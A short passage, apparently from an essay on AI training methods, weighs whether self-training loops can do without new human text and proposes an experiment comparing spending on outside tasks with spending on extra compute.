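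The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that self-training loops can do without new human text but need a supply of new tasks and reliable grading. Phi-4 had a stronger model as its teacher, and reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic depends on tasks and rewards whose origins are mostly undisclosed. Spending on environments fits this claim well, but it fits price as an explanation equally well, because a company might buy an environment when that is cheaper than having its own model build one.

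To test whether a stalled self-training loop needs outside data or just improves more cheaply with it, a developer could train two copies of the model, spending the same amount on new outside tasks for one and on extra compute for the other. If the copy with extra compute improved, but more slowly, outside data would be the cheaper option. If that copy didn't improve even with several times the budget, the loop would need something from outside.
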